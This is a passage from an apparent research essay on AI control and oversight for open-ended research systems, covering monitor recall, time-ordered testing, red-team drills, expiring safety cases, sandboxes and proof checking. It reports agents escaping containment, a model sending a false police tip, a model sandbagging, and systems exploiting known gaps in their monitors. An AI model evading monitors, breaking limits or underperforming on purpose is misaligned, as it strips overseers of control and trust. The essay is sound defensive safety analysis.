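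Yang and colleagues' benchmark included a version of this test. A monitor trained on insecure code caught nearly all insecure code but only 22% of specification gaming in code.

The developer should report the lowest of these figures as well as the average. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of outputs from each of eight held-out kinds and 5% from each of two others. Its average recall is 73%, but a system that knows the monitor's weaknesses would produce only the last two kinds.

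The lowest of several measured recalls is partly a matter of chance. If the monitor's true recall were 50% on all ten kinds of harmful output, and the test had 20 outputs of each kind, the lowest measured recall would typically be about a third. The developer should retest the worst kind on fresh outputs before concluding that the monitor is especially bad at it.

Choosing how much to leave out is harder, because if the developer removes one sort of insecure code from training but keeps closely related sorts, the monitor may recognise the missing one by its resemblance to them. It would help to run the test several times, leaving out first a single flaw, then every related flaw, then all insecure code. If recall fell from 90% to 70% and then to 25%, the developer would know that the monitor can recognise variations on flaws it was trained on but misses most examples of a new category.

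Auditors need the same test. If they know that this week's planted harm is a slow-acting poison, they will look for slow-acting poisons. The developer should keep the held-out kind of harm secret from them and record how often they recognise it in the outputs they read. If the monitor flags 60% of the outputs containing a held-out kind of harm, and auditors recognise the harm in half of those, the safeguard catches 30%.

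The results will probably overstate the monitor's performance, as in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, because somebody had to name each held-out kind of harmful output and the monitor may have read about it in its original training.

Held-out kinds also get used up. When a monitor does badly on one, the developer will want to fix the monitor, and that kind is then no longer unfamiliar. An outside evaluator could keep some kinds in reserve and report only the scores, but the developer would still gradually learn from repeated scores what to change.

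### Freezing the monitor and testing it on later outputs

Testing by date avoids part of this problem, because a monitor last updated in January cannot have learned from outputs that first appeared in February. Computer security researchers have tested malware detectors this way, and it made a large difference to the results.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, studied detectors of malicious Android apps. Published detectors had reached F1 scores of up to 0.99. This score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malicious:

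F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Researchers had usually mixed apps from all dates before dividing them into a training set and a test set. Malware comes in families of related programs, so the training set was likely to contain at least one member of each family in the test set. In real use, some malware comes from families that did not exist when developers trained the detector.

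Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of the next two years. The table gives their results for two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, with the figures for later apps averaged over the 24 months. The minimum recall in the mixed test follows from the F1 score, because an F1 of 0.91 requires recall of at least 83%, even with perfect precision.

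| | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with all dates mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| F1 on later apps | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Recall with all dates mixed | at least 83% | at least 71% |
| Recall on later apps | 48% | 20% |
| Precision on later apps | 75% | 77% |

Most of the decline was in recall, which is more dangerous than a rise in false alarms because operators notice false alarms but not missed apps.

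The ranking of the detectors also changed over time. A third detector, based on deep learning, had the best average F1 over the two years (0.64), although DREBIN did better for the first few months. Developers who update their monitor every month might therefore choose a different one from those who update it every two years.

An AI developer with a year of stored outputs could run this test straight away. They would build the monitor using only what was available on 1 January, then measure its recall on outputs from February, March and so on. Plotting recall by month would show how fast the monitor goes out of date.

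Pendlebury and colleagues also require the harmful and harmless cases in each part of the test to come from the same period. Otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of malicious apps from safe ones. A control evaluation has a similar weakness if one model writes the red team's harmful outputs and another writes the harmless ones, since the monitor may learn to recognise the red team model's style instead.

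They also require a realistic share of malware in the test. One version of MaMaDroid scored 0.96 when 90% of the later apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were. Its recall was the same in both tests, but the first had so few harmless apps that few false alarms were possible. In the running example, only 0.02% of outputs are harmful. A monitor with DREBIN's false alarm rate on later apps, about 1.5%, would raise around 1,500 false alarms a day, while the auditors can read only 200 outputs a day.

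These detectors were much simpler than a modern language model, which may go out of date more slowly because it draws on far broader knowledge. But the comparison with malware is apt in one respect, because malware writers also try to avoid detection. An AI system looking for gaps in its monitor might change its outputs faster than malware writers change their code.

The test also needs a way to eventually tell which outputs were harmful. Pendlebury and colleagues relied on the verdicts of many antivirus programs, which tend to settle about a year after an app appears. They excluded apps that only a few of the programs had flagged, about 13% of the archive they drew on. Nothing comparable exists for new enzymes or proofs, and a year may not be long enough. Harmful outputs that nobody has recognised by then will be counted as harmless.

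### What a few new labels can do

Pendlebury and colleagues also tested whether updating the detectors would help. Every month they gave each detector the correct labels for the apps it was least certain about, then retrained it. The table shows the average F1 over the two years.

| Share of apps labelled each month | Labels over two years | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
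| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave DREBIN more than half the improvement it got from labelling all of them. This is good evidence that a small amount of continuing human work can slow a monitor's decline. But even with every app labelled, neither detector returned to its score in the mixed test. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), also warns that retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

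Auditors would find it harder to keep up with a research system, because one percent of its outputs is 1,000 a day, five times the audit budget. Labelling only the cases a monitor is least certain about would also miss any harmful design that the monitor confidently rates as safe.

If developers update a monitor regularly, they need to test the updating method as well as individual versions. They would retrain the monitor on each month's labels, using only those available at the time, and test it on the following month's data. Including labels that arrived a year later would train the monitor on information that was not yet available.

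### Keeping the red team ignorant of the monitor's categories

A red team that has read a monitor's list of harms will tend to produce harms from that list. If the team doesn't know the list, it may produce some harms that aren't on it. The developer can then measure what share of the team's harmful outputs fit none of the monitor's categories, and how many of those the monitor catches.

Keeping a red team uninformed about the safeguards conflicts with one of the reasons Clymer and colleagues give for trusting red teams, which is that a team that knows the safeguards can plan around them. A developer could use two teams, an informed one to look for the best way past the known safeguards and an uninformed one to look for harms that the safeguards' designers overlooked.

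Two uninformed teams working separately can also give a rough idea of what both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, then checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one team finds 20 kinds of harm, the other finds 15, and 10 kinds are on both lists, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30 kinds.

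Together the teams have found 25 kinds of harm, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every kind is equally easy to find. Teams with similar training tend to think of the same harms, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Kinds that neither team could think of don't affect the overlap, so this method can show that a search is incomplete but not that it is complete.

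Automated search can find a wider range of attacks than people can. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) keeps a grid of attacks on a language model, arranged by features such as the kind of harm and the style of attack. One model writes variations on attacks already in the grid, and another judges whether each variation works better than the attack in the cell that matches its features. If so, the variation replaces that attack. A grid with ten kinds of harm and ten styles can therefore collect 100 different attacks, whereas a search for the single best attack might return 100 versions of the same one.

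Sheth and colleagues cite this work as a template for testing open-ended systems. They want red teams to test the whole process as it develops, including rare events and unusual directions of exploration, because testing one fixed model would miss problems that emerge over time.

People choose the grid's rows and columns, so the search can find many new ways to cause a listed harm but has nowhere to put a harm outside the list. A developer could let the search add a row when it finds something that fits none of them, but this would require a way to tell a new harm from a meaningless oddity. Hughes and colleagues expect language models to be useful for judging novelty, since they have learned from human writing what people find interesting. This may work for harms that resemble those people already write about, but it could also lead the search away from a danger that looks dull.

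According to its November post, OpenAI searches for failures in its containment by having teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries, or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. It is easy to check whether the models have succeeded, so they can use very inventive methods without an evaluator having to understand them. The search therefore provides strong evidence about known harms caused by new methods, but no evidence about research results that are dangerous in themselves.

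### Measuring the time to recognition

The developer needs to measure the time between the first harmful output of a new kind and the moment somebody recognises it as harmful. A recall figure doesn't show how much harm a system could do in that time.

In the running example, suppose a new kind of harm appears in two outputs a day. The monitor never flags it, and auditors read 0.2% of all outputs at random and recognise this harm in half of the cases they read. Each harmful output then has a chance of

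0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001

of being recognised. On average, recognition takes 1,000 harmful outputs, or 500 days. If the monitor instead flagged 30% of these outputs and auditors read every flag, it would take about seven outputs, or between three and four days. A monitor with a recall of 30% looks poor in an ordinary evaluation, but here it shortens the exposure by more than a year.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern being raised, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It allows staff another half-hour to check the alert, so the whole response should take about an hour.

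The one-hour response time starts only when something raises a concern. An unforeseen kind of harm may take far longer to notice than to respond to. Users took two weeks to notice the changes that OpenClaw made to its own instructions, and scientists took more than 40 years to discover what chlorofluorocarbons could do to the ozone layer. Responding in a minute instead of an hour would have made no difference in either case.

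A developer could use unannounced drills to measure how long harmful outputs go undetected. The red team would add outputs of a held-out kind, in a form that can't do any damage, to the system's ordinary work without telling the monitor's operators or the auditors. It would then record how long each one took to find.

The results must include the planted outputs that nobody found. Suppose people find six of ten planted outputs within two days, and the other four are still undiscovered when the drill ends after 90 days. The average time to find the six might be one day, but the more important result is that 40% of the outputs went undiscovered for at least 90 days.

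The developer also has to estimate how much harm each kind could do in that time. If the harm builds up steadily, the estimate is the number of harmful outputs a day, multiplied by the harm from each output and by the number of days. This formula doesn't apply if a single output, such as a published design, does nearly all the damage.

Drills have the same limit as other planted tests, because the red team knows what it planted. Real discoveries can supplement them if the developer keeps good records. When somebody recognises a new kind of harm, staff can search old records for the first instance and calculate how long it went unnoticed. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which is meant to make incident investigations reliable. Such records would also suit this measurement.

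### Turning incidents into tests

OpenAI wrote new tests based on incidents in which its long-running model misbehaved in ways the existing tests had missed. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests also led to safer behaviour in actual use, but gives no figures. Tests based on incidents have an advantage over invented ones because they cover kinds of failure that have really happened. They also reflect how long the system works in practice, which matters for failures that appear only after hours of activity.

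Reproducing an incident can be difficult. Sheth and colleagues warn that small differences early in an open-ended process can lead to very different results later. OpenAI's replays had the same problem, partly because the reconstruction was imperfect. A single clean replay is weak evidence that a behaviour has gone. If a model repeats the behaviour in 20% of attempts, there is an 11% chance that it won't appear even in ten attempts.

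A developer also needs to know whether fixing old incidents helps with new ones. To find out, the developer could run a time-ordered test, building a monitor from every incident up to the end of June, freezing it, and testing it on the incidents from July to September. OpenAI could try this with the six reports it published in September. If a monitor based on earlier failures caught all six, that would be much better evidence than catching the failures it had learned from, although six incidents are too few for a precise estimate.

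### Safety cases that expire

If a monitor's performance declines over time, a safety case based on that performance should not last indefinitely. A developer could give the case an expiry date, list events that would reopen it, or both.

Suppose a new monitor's recall is 95% and falls by three percentage points a month in a time-ordered test. If the safety case requires at least 88%, the case should expire after two months. If experts need a month to review each new case, they will spend half their time on this one system, so the developer may prefer a monitor whose recall starts lower but declines more slowly.

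*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) adapts a method from the self-driving car industry to keep a safety case up to date between full reviews. The developer connects claims in the case to measurements of the system. When a measurement changes, software can help identify which claims to review. This is less work than reviewing the whole document each time and makes outdated evidence harder to overlook.

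The events that reopen a case differ in how much they depend on somebody recognising a harm.

| What reopens the case | Must somebody recognise the new harm first? |
|---|---|
| A fixed date passes | No |
| The system gains new abilities or moves to a new field | No |
| The system recognises tests more often than a set limit | No |
| The monitor's recall falls below a set limit | Yes, to include the harm in the test |
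| An incident of a new kind occurs | Yes |

For unforeseen harms, the first three are the most useful. A safety case that is reopened only after an incident could stay in force for years while harmful outputs pass as harmless. A date or a change of field forces a review even when everything seems fine. A review that repeats the old tests with the same scorers will probably reach the same conclusion, so each review should include some new held-out kinds and people who did not write the original case.

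OpenAI already has some of these arrangements. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets policy on dangerous capabilities, allows staff to reconsider a safety assessment when new data appear, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend measuring whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting limits beyond which work must stop. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, not the model's later use inside or outside the company.

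OpenAI has since gone further for research, requiring every job in which AI agents produce outputs to be linked to an approved safety case, according to Raj. Control Room gives each job an identification number, which the software that runs the model checks before producing more output. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. In November, OpenAI also described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it becomes available to outsiders.

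The link to Control Room could make expiry dates hard to ignore. When a safety case expired, Control Room could refuse further output to every job that relied on that case until researchers renewed it. This would only ensure that each job had an approved case, not that the evidence justified the approval.

### The case for oversight that learns

Sheth and colleagues propose overseers that develop alongside the system they watch. Such an overseer would specialise in safety, learn about new types of output as they appeared, and adjust how much uncertainty it tolerated. It might itself be open-ended. They think one round of testing before release cannot be enough, because the system will keep changing.

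Hughes and colleagues are more hopeful about learning from failures. They reason that if nobody can predict what new knowledge will bring, some safety problems may be impossible to prevent but possible to solve once they appear. They therefore want safety to be "anti-fragile", Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for things that get stronger when something goes wrong. People would need to notice new risks, understand them and coordinate a response quickly.

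OpenAI applies a version of this idea by giving a limited number of people monitored access to a model and basing new tests on the problems that appear. It accepts that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The malware results also support this approach, because a small number of new labels produced a large improvement.

But learning from a failure requires somebody to notice it and enough people to survive it.

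### The first failure has to be noticed

Retraining can make oversight worse if people have labelled harmful outputs as harmless. Suppose a monitor flags 30% of a new kind of harmful output, but auditors who read the flagged outputs see nothing wrong and record each flag as a false alarm. After the developer retrains the monitor on these records, it flags only 5% of such outputs.

OpenAI's monitor for long-running sessions carries some of this risk, although the company does not describe training it on users' decisions. The monitor interrupted people often at first, and OpenAI has been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening protection. If users don't recognise a harm and choose to continue, their decision looks the same as a correct response to a false alarm.

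The system's outputs may also change how people judge them. Sheth and colleagues worry that open-ended systems could gradually make inaccurate scientific claims seem normal, while human preferences adapt to what the systems produce. Auditors who had approved a thousand similar designs would probably be less likely to question the next one. To check for this, a developer could occasionally give old outputs to people who have never worked with the system and compare their verdicts with the auditors'.

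A monitor that learns also has to stay trustworthy, because a control argument depends on the monitor not working against its operators, and each update could change that. The more the monitor resembles the system it watches, the harder it may be to show that it is still trustworthy. Frequent updates bring the monitor more up to date with the system's recent work but leave the developer less time to examine each version.

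### The first failure has to be survivable

Even when people notice every failure, learning from failures can be too dangerous. Suppose a system will eventually produce 20 unforeseen kinds of harm, and the first instance of each has a 1% chance of being catastrophic. The chance that at least one of them is catastrophic is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

If limits on the system reduce the chance for each kind to 0.1%, the total falls to about 2%, so adaptive oversight is much safer when the system can't do a lot of damage at once. Sheth and colleagues recommend limits of this sort, such as keeping a system in a closed environment or restricting its real-world actions, until oversight methods improve.

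Small trials can make a harm survivable, but they can also make it harder to notice. For example, if a research system designs a food additive that causes a serious illness in one person in 10,000, a trial with 300 people has only about a 3% chance of making anyone ill. If a million people then eat the additive, about 100 will become ill, and doctors may see the pattern. Chlorofluorocarbons were a more extreme example, because no trial in a few thousand refrigerators could have measurably affected the ozone layer.

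Hughes and colleagues recognise a similar problem for governments, which have to balance learning about a new technology against the risk that it becomes too established to remove. A developer can reduce this conflict by increasing use in small steps and waiting long enough at each step for problems to appear. This suits harms that grow with the number of users, but is less suitable for delayed harms because the wait may have to last decades. It also offers little protection against a single design that anyone can copy.

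A system with harmful goals can also behave well throughout a restricted trial and cause harm only after the developer relaxes the restrictions. A successful trial is therefore better evidence about accidents than about deliberate harm, which is what a control argument has to cover.

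## Which safety arguments do not depend on recognising the harm?

The measurements proposed so far all depend on somebody eventually recognising the harm. A developer can also make safety arguments that depend much less on this. They can limit what the system does, accept only outputs that come with a proof, restrict how people use the outputs, or argue that the system is unable or unwilling to cause serious harm. Most of these approaches make an open-ended system less valuable.

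### Limits on what the system can do

An allowlist can block harmful actions that nobody foresaw, because the developer lists the actions the system may take and the software refuses everything else. A filter that blocks dangerous commands, by contrast, lets through any that are missing from its list. With an allowlist, a research system might be allowed only to read three scientific databases, run code on an isolated machine and write to one folder. If it invented a new way to do damage over the internet, it would have no connection to use.

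The argument depends on the harm having to pass through a channel the developer controls. If it does, the argument can be very strong, because the software that enforces the limit can be simple enough to check thoroughly. Suppose engineers examine a network gateway and conclude that there is one chance in 1,000 that it, or anything it relies on, contains a fault that would let the system out. The system's chance of getting through the gateway is then at most one in 1,000, however well it searches, because in the other 999 cases there is no such fault to find. A monitor with a 5% miss rate gives no such protection against a system that can identify which outputs the monitor misses.

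Bloomfield and Rushby, whose reliability calculations appeared earlier, similarly recommend placing as little trust as possible in the AI component and surrounding it with guards, simpler components that check its behaviour while it runs. Engineers can understand a simple guard well enough to give strong assurance about it, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for the AI itself.

They also note that many guards have to perceive the world, which is the main difficulty. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians must first detect them, which normally takes machine learning, so the guard may fail in the same conditions as the system it guards. A guard that checks whether an enzyme is dangerous would be in a worse position, since no sensor detects danger in general.

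### A simple controller that takes over

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a design called Simplex for systems whose main software is too complicated to verify. A complex controller does the normal work, backed up by a simple one that performs less well but that engineers have good reason to trust. A switch monitors the machine and hands over to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the older 747's.

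Suppose an AI system runs a chemistry laboratory where a vessel must stay at or below 100°C. The switch reads the temperature every second, in which time it can rise by 2°C. After a handover, it can rise by another 6°C before the simple controller's cooling takes effect. The AI may therefore stay in charge only while the temperature T satisfies

T + 2 + 6 ≤ 100, or T ≤ 92.

The switch responds to a thermometer reading, so it works without anyone understanding the chemistry. The rule would still apply if the AI were mixing compounds that nobody has mixed before, for reasons nobody can follow.

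But the figures of 2 and 6 come from experience with familiar reactions. If a new reaction heats the vessel ten times as fast, the temperature can go from 91°C to 111°C between two readings. To allow for such reactions, the developer would have to subtract 20 and 60 instead, which lowers the threshold to 20°C. The laboratory could then do almost nothing at or above room temperature, so the wider margin would protect against unfamiliar reactions by ruling out most of them, along with any discoveries they might have produced.

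A research system has one advantage over an aircraft because its simple controller can usually just stop the work, while an aircraft has to keep flying. This advantage ends when a design leaves the laboratory, because the people who have it can still use it after the system is stopped.

### Defining an incident by the limit that an agent broke

Three American agencies have adopted a definition of failure based on limits. They are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), came out in October. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.)

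In an "SI control incident", one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise limits the operator set to define the task or keep people in control. The incident need not affect anyone outside. NIST, NSA and CISA give examples that don't involve hacking, such as moving machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders or making payments.

Staff who use this definition can respond to an action without first working out what damage it might do. When OpenAI's model published its method for the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest gained from it, but the model had still broken a limit. Staff still have to use some judgement, because the action must be "significant" and the limits can be implicit.

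The agencies recommend giving agents only the access their task requires, sending any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expecting agents to find and exploit weaknesses often. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes further recommendations, including planting "canaries" that reveal when an agent has gone outside its permitted area. A canary could be a file that no legitimate task would open, so an alarm would be informative even if nobody understood what the agent was trying to do. The recommendations also include stopping affected runs automatically and confirming that the limits work before restarting anything. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have a shutdown policy for monitor failures, which is sensible because a system that keeps running without its monitor no longer fits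 the safety case.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes voluntary guidance on securing the environments where developers test AI models, and calls it the federal government's most detailed on the subject. Australian guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, gives similar advice on permissions and emergency shutdown, and warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It covers testing but not everyday use.

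In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company objects to the American definition of a control incident. Under that definition, if an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, the agent's actions count as instructed and are excluded. The complaint seems fair from the point of view of anyone harmed, because the agent still crossed the limit.

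The definition has a larger gap for unforeseen harms. Suppose a chemist asks a research system for a better refrigerant, and the system designs one that will destroy the ozone layer. The system has done what the chemist asked and broken no limit, so this does not count as a control incident. According to MeriTalk, NIST acknowledges in a separate report the general problem that a technically secure system can still cause harm through incorrect outputs or unsafe decisions.

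### Containment failures in 2026

Action limits protect people only while they work, and several failed in 2026. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached real organisations' systems. OpenAI disclosed a similar case, in which a test environment that should have been isolated was connected to the internet. In the Hugging Face incident, the isolation was in place, but the agents got past it through a previously unknown flaw.

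SC Media's commentator argues for distinguishing these two kinds of failure, and a safety case should do so too. In the misconfigured environments, the limit the developer claimed did not exist. Checking each environment before use would catch many of these errors. In the Hugging Face incident, the limit existed but was weaker than anyone realised, which is harder to rule out. That incident strengthens the case for enforcing limits with simple components, since they have fewer places where a flaw could go unnoticed.

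A TechRadar columnist counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party. That is too many for a developer to assume containment, although we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many runs there were and how many incidents went unreported.

Containment failures are easier to confirm than dangerous research results. Good records can show months later whether an agent contacted an outside computer, but someone still has to check them. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and according to the same column nobody noticed for 72 days.

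The limits also have to cover everything an agent can reach. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a workshop whose participants doubted that isolating one machine would contain an agent connected to many tools and services. The operator may also have to cancel the agent's passwords and permissions on other systems. Some participants warned that failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is a reason to make shutdown automatic.

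### How a design does harm outside the sandbox

Even a perfect sandbox controls only what the system does, and a design can cause damage through what people do with it. Suppose a research system can do nothing except send finished designs to a group of chemists. That is enough to repeat the damage done by chlorofluorocarbons. The chemists read the design, a factory makes the gas and families buy refrigerators, all without meaning any harm.

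The developer could remove that permission, but then the system would be useless. This is the main reason action limits work better for an agent that books travel, whose risk lies mostly in its actions, than for one that does research. Much of the research system's risk lies in the output that people wanted from it.

Ideas are harder to contain than physical products because people can copy them easily and nobody can take them back. Even knowing that a result exists may help others reproduce it, much as Gowers's hint to look for a counterexample would have helped with the unit distance problem. If an AI system found a dangerous result, a developer who announced the discovery would give others a clue to finding it, even without releasing the details.

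### Outputs that carry a proof

A developer can require every output to come with a proof that it has some stated property, and run the proof through a sound checker, which is a program that accepts only valid proofs. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, makes each step of a proof explicit enough for a computer to check against fixed rules of logic. Checking a proof this way does not require understanding the idea behind it, so it works however original the idea is.

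The same method works for software. In proof-carrying code, which dates from the 1990s, a program comes with a proof that it obeys some rule, such as never writing outside its own part of the computer's memory. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. An untrusted system can write both the program and the proof, because a checker without faults rejects every invalid proof, even when the system is trying to deceive.

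OpenAI's release of mathematical research on 6 October 2026 shows what this can do at scale. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the 722 manuscripts formed 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Human referees could not keep up with research produced at that rate.

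Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, and errors soon appeared. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours. Infobae adds that OpenAI corrected others with invalid conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but is worried about the proofs that no computer has checked.

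If OpenAI had published only the main results with Lean proofs, it would have released about 156 and held back about 216, assuming each family has one main result. Most of those 216 are probably correct. Requiring a sound checker's approval keeps out every invalid proof, but it also keeps out true results that nobody has yet put into a form the checker can verify. Fewer true results should be held back over time, since OpenAI intends to add more Lean proofs as it obtains them.

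### What a valid proof leaves open

Somebody still has to confirm that the system proved the right property. The evolved sorting program that always returned an empty list could be proved to produce sorted output. The developer would also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

A version of this problem arose with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen compared the computer-checked Lean proof with the written paper and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result may well hold, but the computer checked a different argument from the written one, so the check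 was not a reason to trust the written one.

A similar dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a sharply critical blog post, argues that the checked proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem specifically excludes. It gives one side of the argument, and it links to press reports that are much more favourable. If the post is right, the announcement was misleading even though a computer had checked every step of the proof.

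Reading a statement is much less work than reading its proof. In the running example, 25 auditors have 200 working hours a day between them, so they can check five proofs a day if each takes 40 hours. If a computer checks the proofs and the auditors read only the statements, at half an hour each, they can get through 400 a day. A sound checker therefore makes the recognition problem much smaller but doesn't remove it.

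A more serious gap remains, because a proof shows that a statement is true, not that people can use it harmlessly. A valid proof of a fast way to break common encryption would pass the checker, and it would be dangerous because it was valid. On 26 October, OpenAI also released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly any algorithm can solve certain problems. According to Hindustan Times, the company released the model's output so that experts could begin to work out what it meant. Nothing suggests that this result is dangerous, but OpenAI published it before anyone had worked out the consequences. If one of them had been dangerous, it would have been too late to withhold the result.

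Outside mathematics and software, it is often impossible to define "harmless" in a form that a computer can check. In 1930 a chemist might have proved, within the best chemical model of the day, that chlorofluorocarbons would neither burn nor poison anyone in a kitchen. Even a correct proof would not have ruled out damage to the ozone layer, because the model did not include the upper atmosphere.

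### Narrow outputs

A developer can avoid some of this risk by restricting the form of the answer. The system could choose a compound from a list of 1,000 existing ones that people have used safely for years, instead of designing one. If vetting a compound took an hour, the auditors in the running example could vet the whole list in five days, before the system gave any answers.

This restriction limits how much information each answer can carry. A choice among 1,000 options carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Specifying an enzyme made of 300 amino acids, with 20 possibilities for each, takes 300 × log₂ 20, or about 1,300 bits, so one choice cannot specify a new enzyme. About 130 choices could encode one if somebody outside knew how to decode them, so the developer also has to limit the number of answers.

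This restriction works well for questions such as which existing drug to try against another disease. The system could find an unexpected use for a familiar compound, and the compound's safety record would still be relevant, although a new dose or patient group might bring new side effects. But the restriction makes outputs safer mainly by making them less new, so the system can no longer produce the new designs people wanted from it.

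### Delay, quarantine and expert review

A developer who wants new designs can quarantine each one before anybody uses it. Storage is cheap, and the delay gives reviewers time to run experiments, consult other experts or examine old outputs with a newer monitor. With a fixed delay, nobody has to recognise a harmful design at the start, but somebody must recognise it before the delay ends.

Suppose there is an independent 10% chance each year that somebody discovers what is wrong with a design. A one-year quarantine then prevents the harm 10% of the time. Five years raises this to 41% and twenty years to 88%. Few developers would wait even five years for a product that is probably safe.

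The 10% figure may also be too high for a design locked in an archive, because people often discover a harm by watching a product in use. Rowland became interested in chlorofluorocarbons after hearing that the scientist James Lovelock had detected them throughout the atmosphere. If the gases had stayed in quarantine, Lovelock would have had nothing to detect. Delay therefore works best for catching harms that experiments or existing knowledge can reveal, and does little to help people form a concept they lack.

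OpenAI used a form of restricted release for its Yang–Mills proof. According to Hindustan Times, the company gave the 1,147-page document to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. They were concerned about errors rather than danger, but a developer could use the same arrangement for a result that might be dangerous.

The committee later released the Lean code while keeping the long document private. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours other groups had started using AI agents to derive similar documents from the code. If a committee withheld most of a dangerous result, others might be able to rebuild it from the part that was released. To decide what to withhold, the committee would have to predict what other people's AI systems could do with what it releases.

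A developer can also release a product but limit how much of it people use. If a factory makes only enough of a new gas to meet 1% of demand, and the damage is proportional to the amount of gas, it does 1% of the damage that meeting full demand would do. This holds whatever the damage is, so nobody has to recognise the harm. Keeping the old product available, as Simplex keeps the simple controller, makes it easier to switch back. Unlike the novelty caps discussed earlier, this limit applies to the use of each product, so it doesn't restrict how original the system's outputs can be.

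Limiting use this way means that a useful invention also does only 1% of its good. The limit offers no protection against something that spreads by itself, such as an organism or a computer virus, and a published idea is almost as hard to restrict. Like any small trial, limited use can also delay the discovery of a rare harm.

### Arguing that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe

An inability argument would make all these restrictions unnecessary, because nobody would have to recognise a catastrophic output if the system could not produce one. But inability is hard to show for an open-ended system. Testers rely on safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and they cannot design one for a way of causing a catastrophe that nobody has imagined.

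Testers can partly avoid this by looking for an ability that every deliberate catastrophe would require. Suppose they establish that any such plan takes at least 64 hours of skilled work without help, and that the system can only complete tasks of up to two hours. The system could then fail even at plans that no tester had thought of. But if the length of task it can complete doubles every four months, it will reach 64 hours after five doublings, or 20 months. A system that learns while in use could also gain the ability between evaluations.

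Capability tests have to measure what the system can do when it tries, so Clymer and colleagues want developers to train it on the dangerous tasks before testing. This gives some protection against a system that underperforms on purpose, or sandbags. Given how well GPT-6 Astra hid its sandbagging, a low score without such training would be weak evidence of inability.

Accidents are a deeper problem for the inability argument, because they don't require an ability to plan harm. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons caused harm just by making something that many people wanted. A system that can invent products that many people adopt can already cause harm this way. The inability argument is therefore most convincing for a system whose inventions nobody would use, and it weakens as the system becomes more valuable.

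### Arguing that the system is trustworthy

A trustworthiness argument relies on the system's own good behaviour, so it covers deliberate harms that no tester has imagined. A system that is not trying to hurt anyone will not deliberately use an unfamiliar method to do so, and it gains nothing from knowing its monitor's weaknesses. The argument also requires little restriction on novel outputs, since operators can let a trustworthy system explore as widely as they wish.

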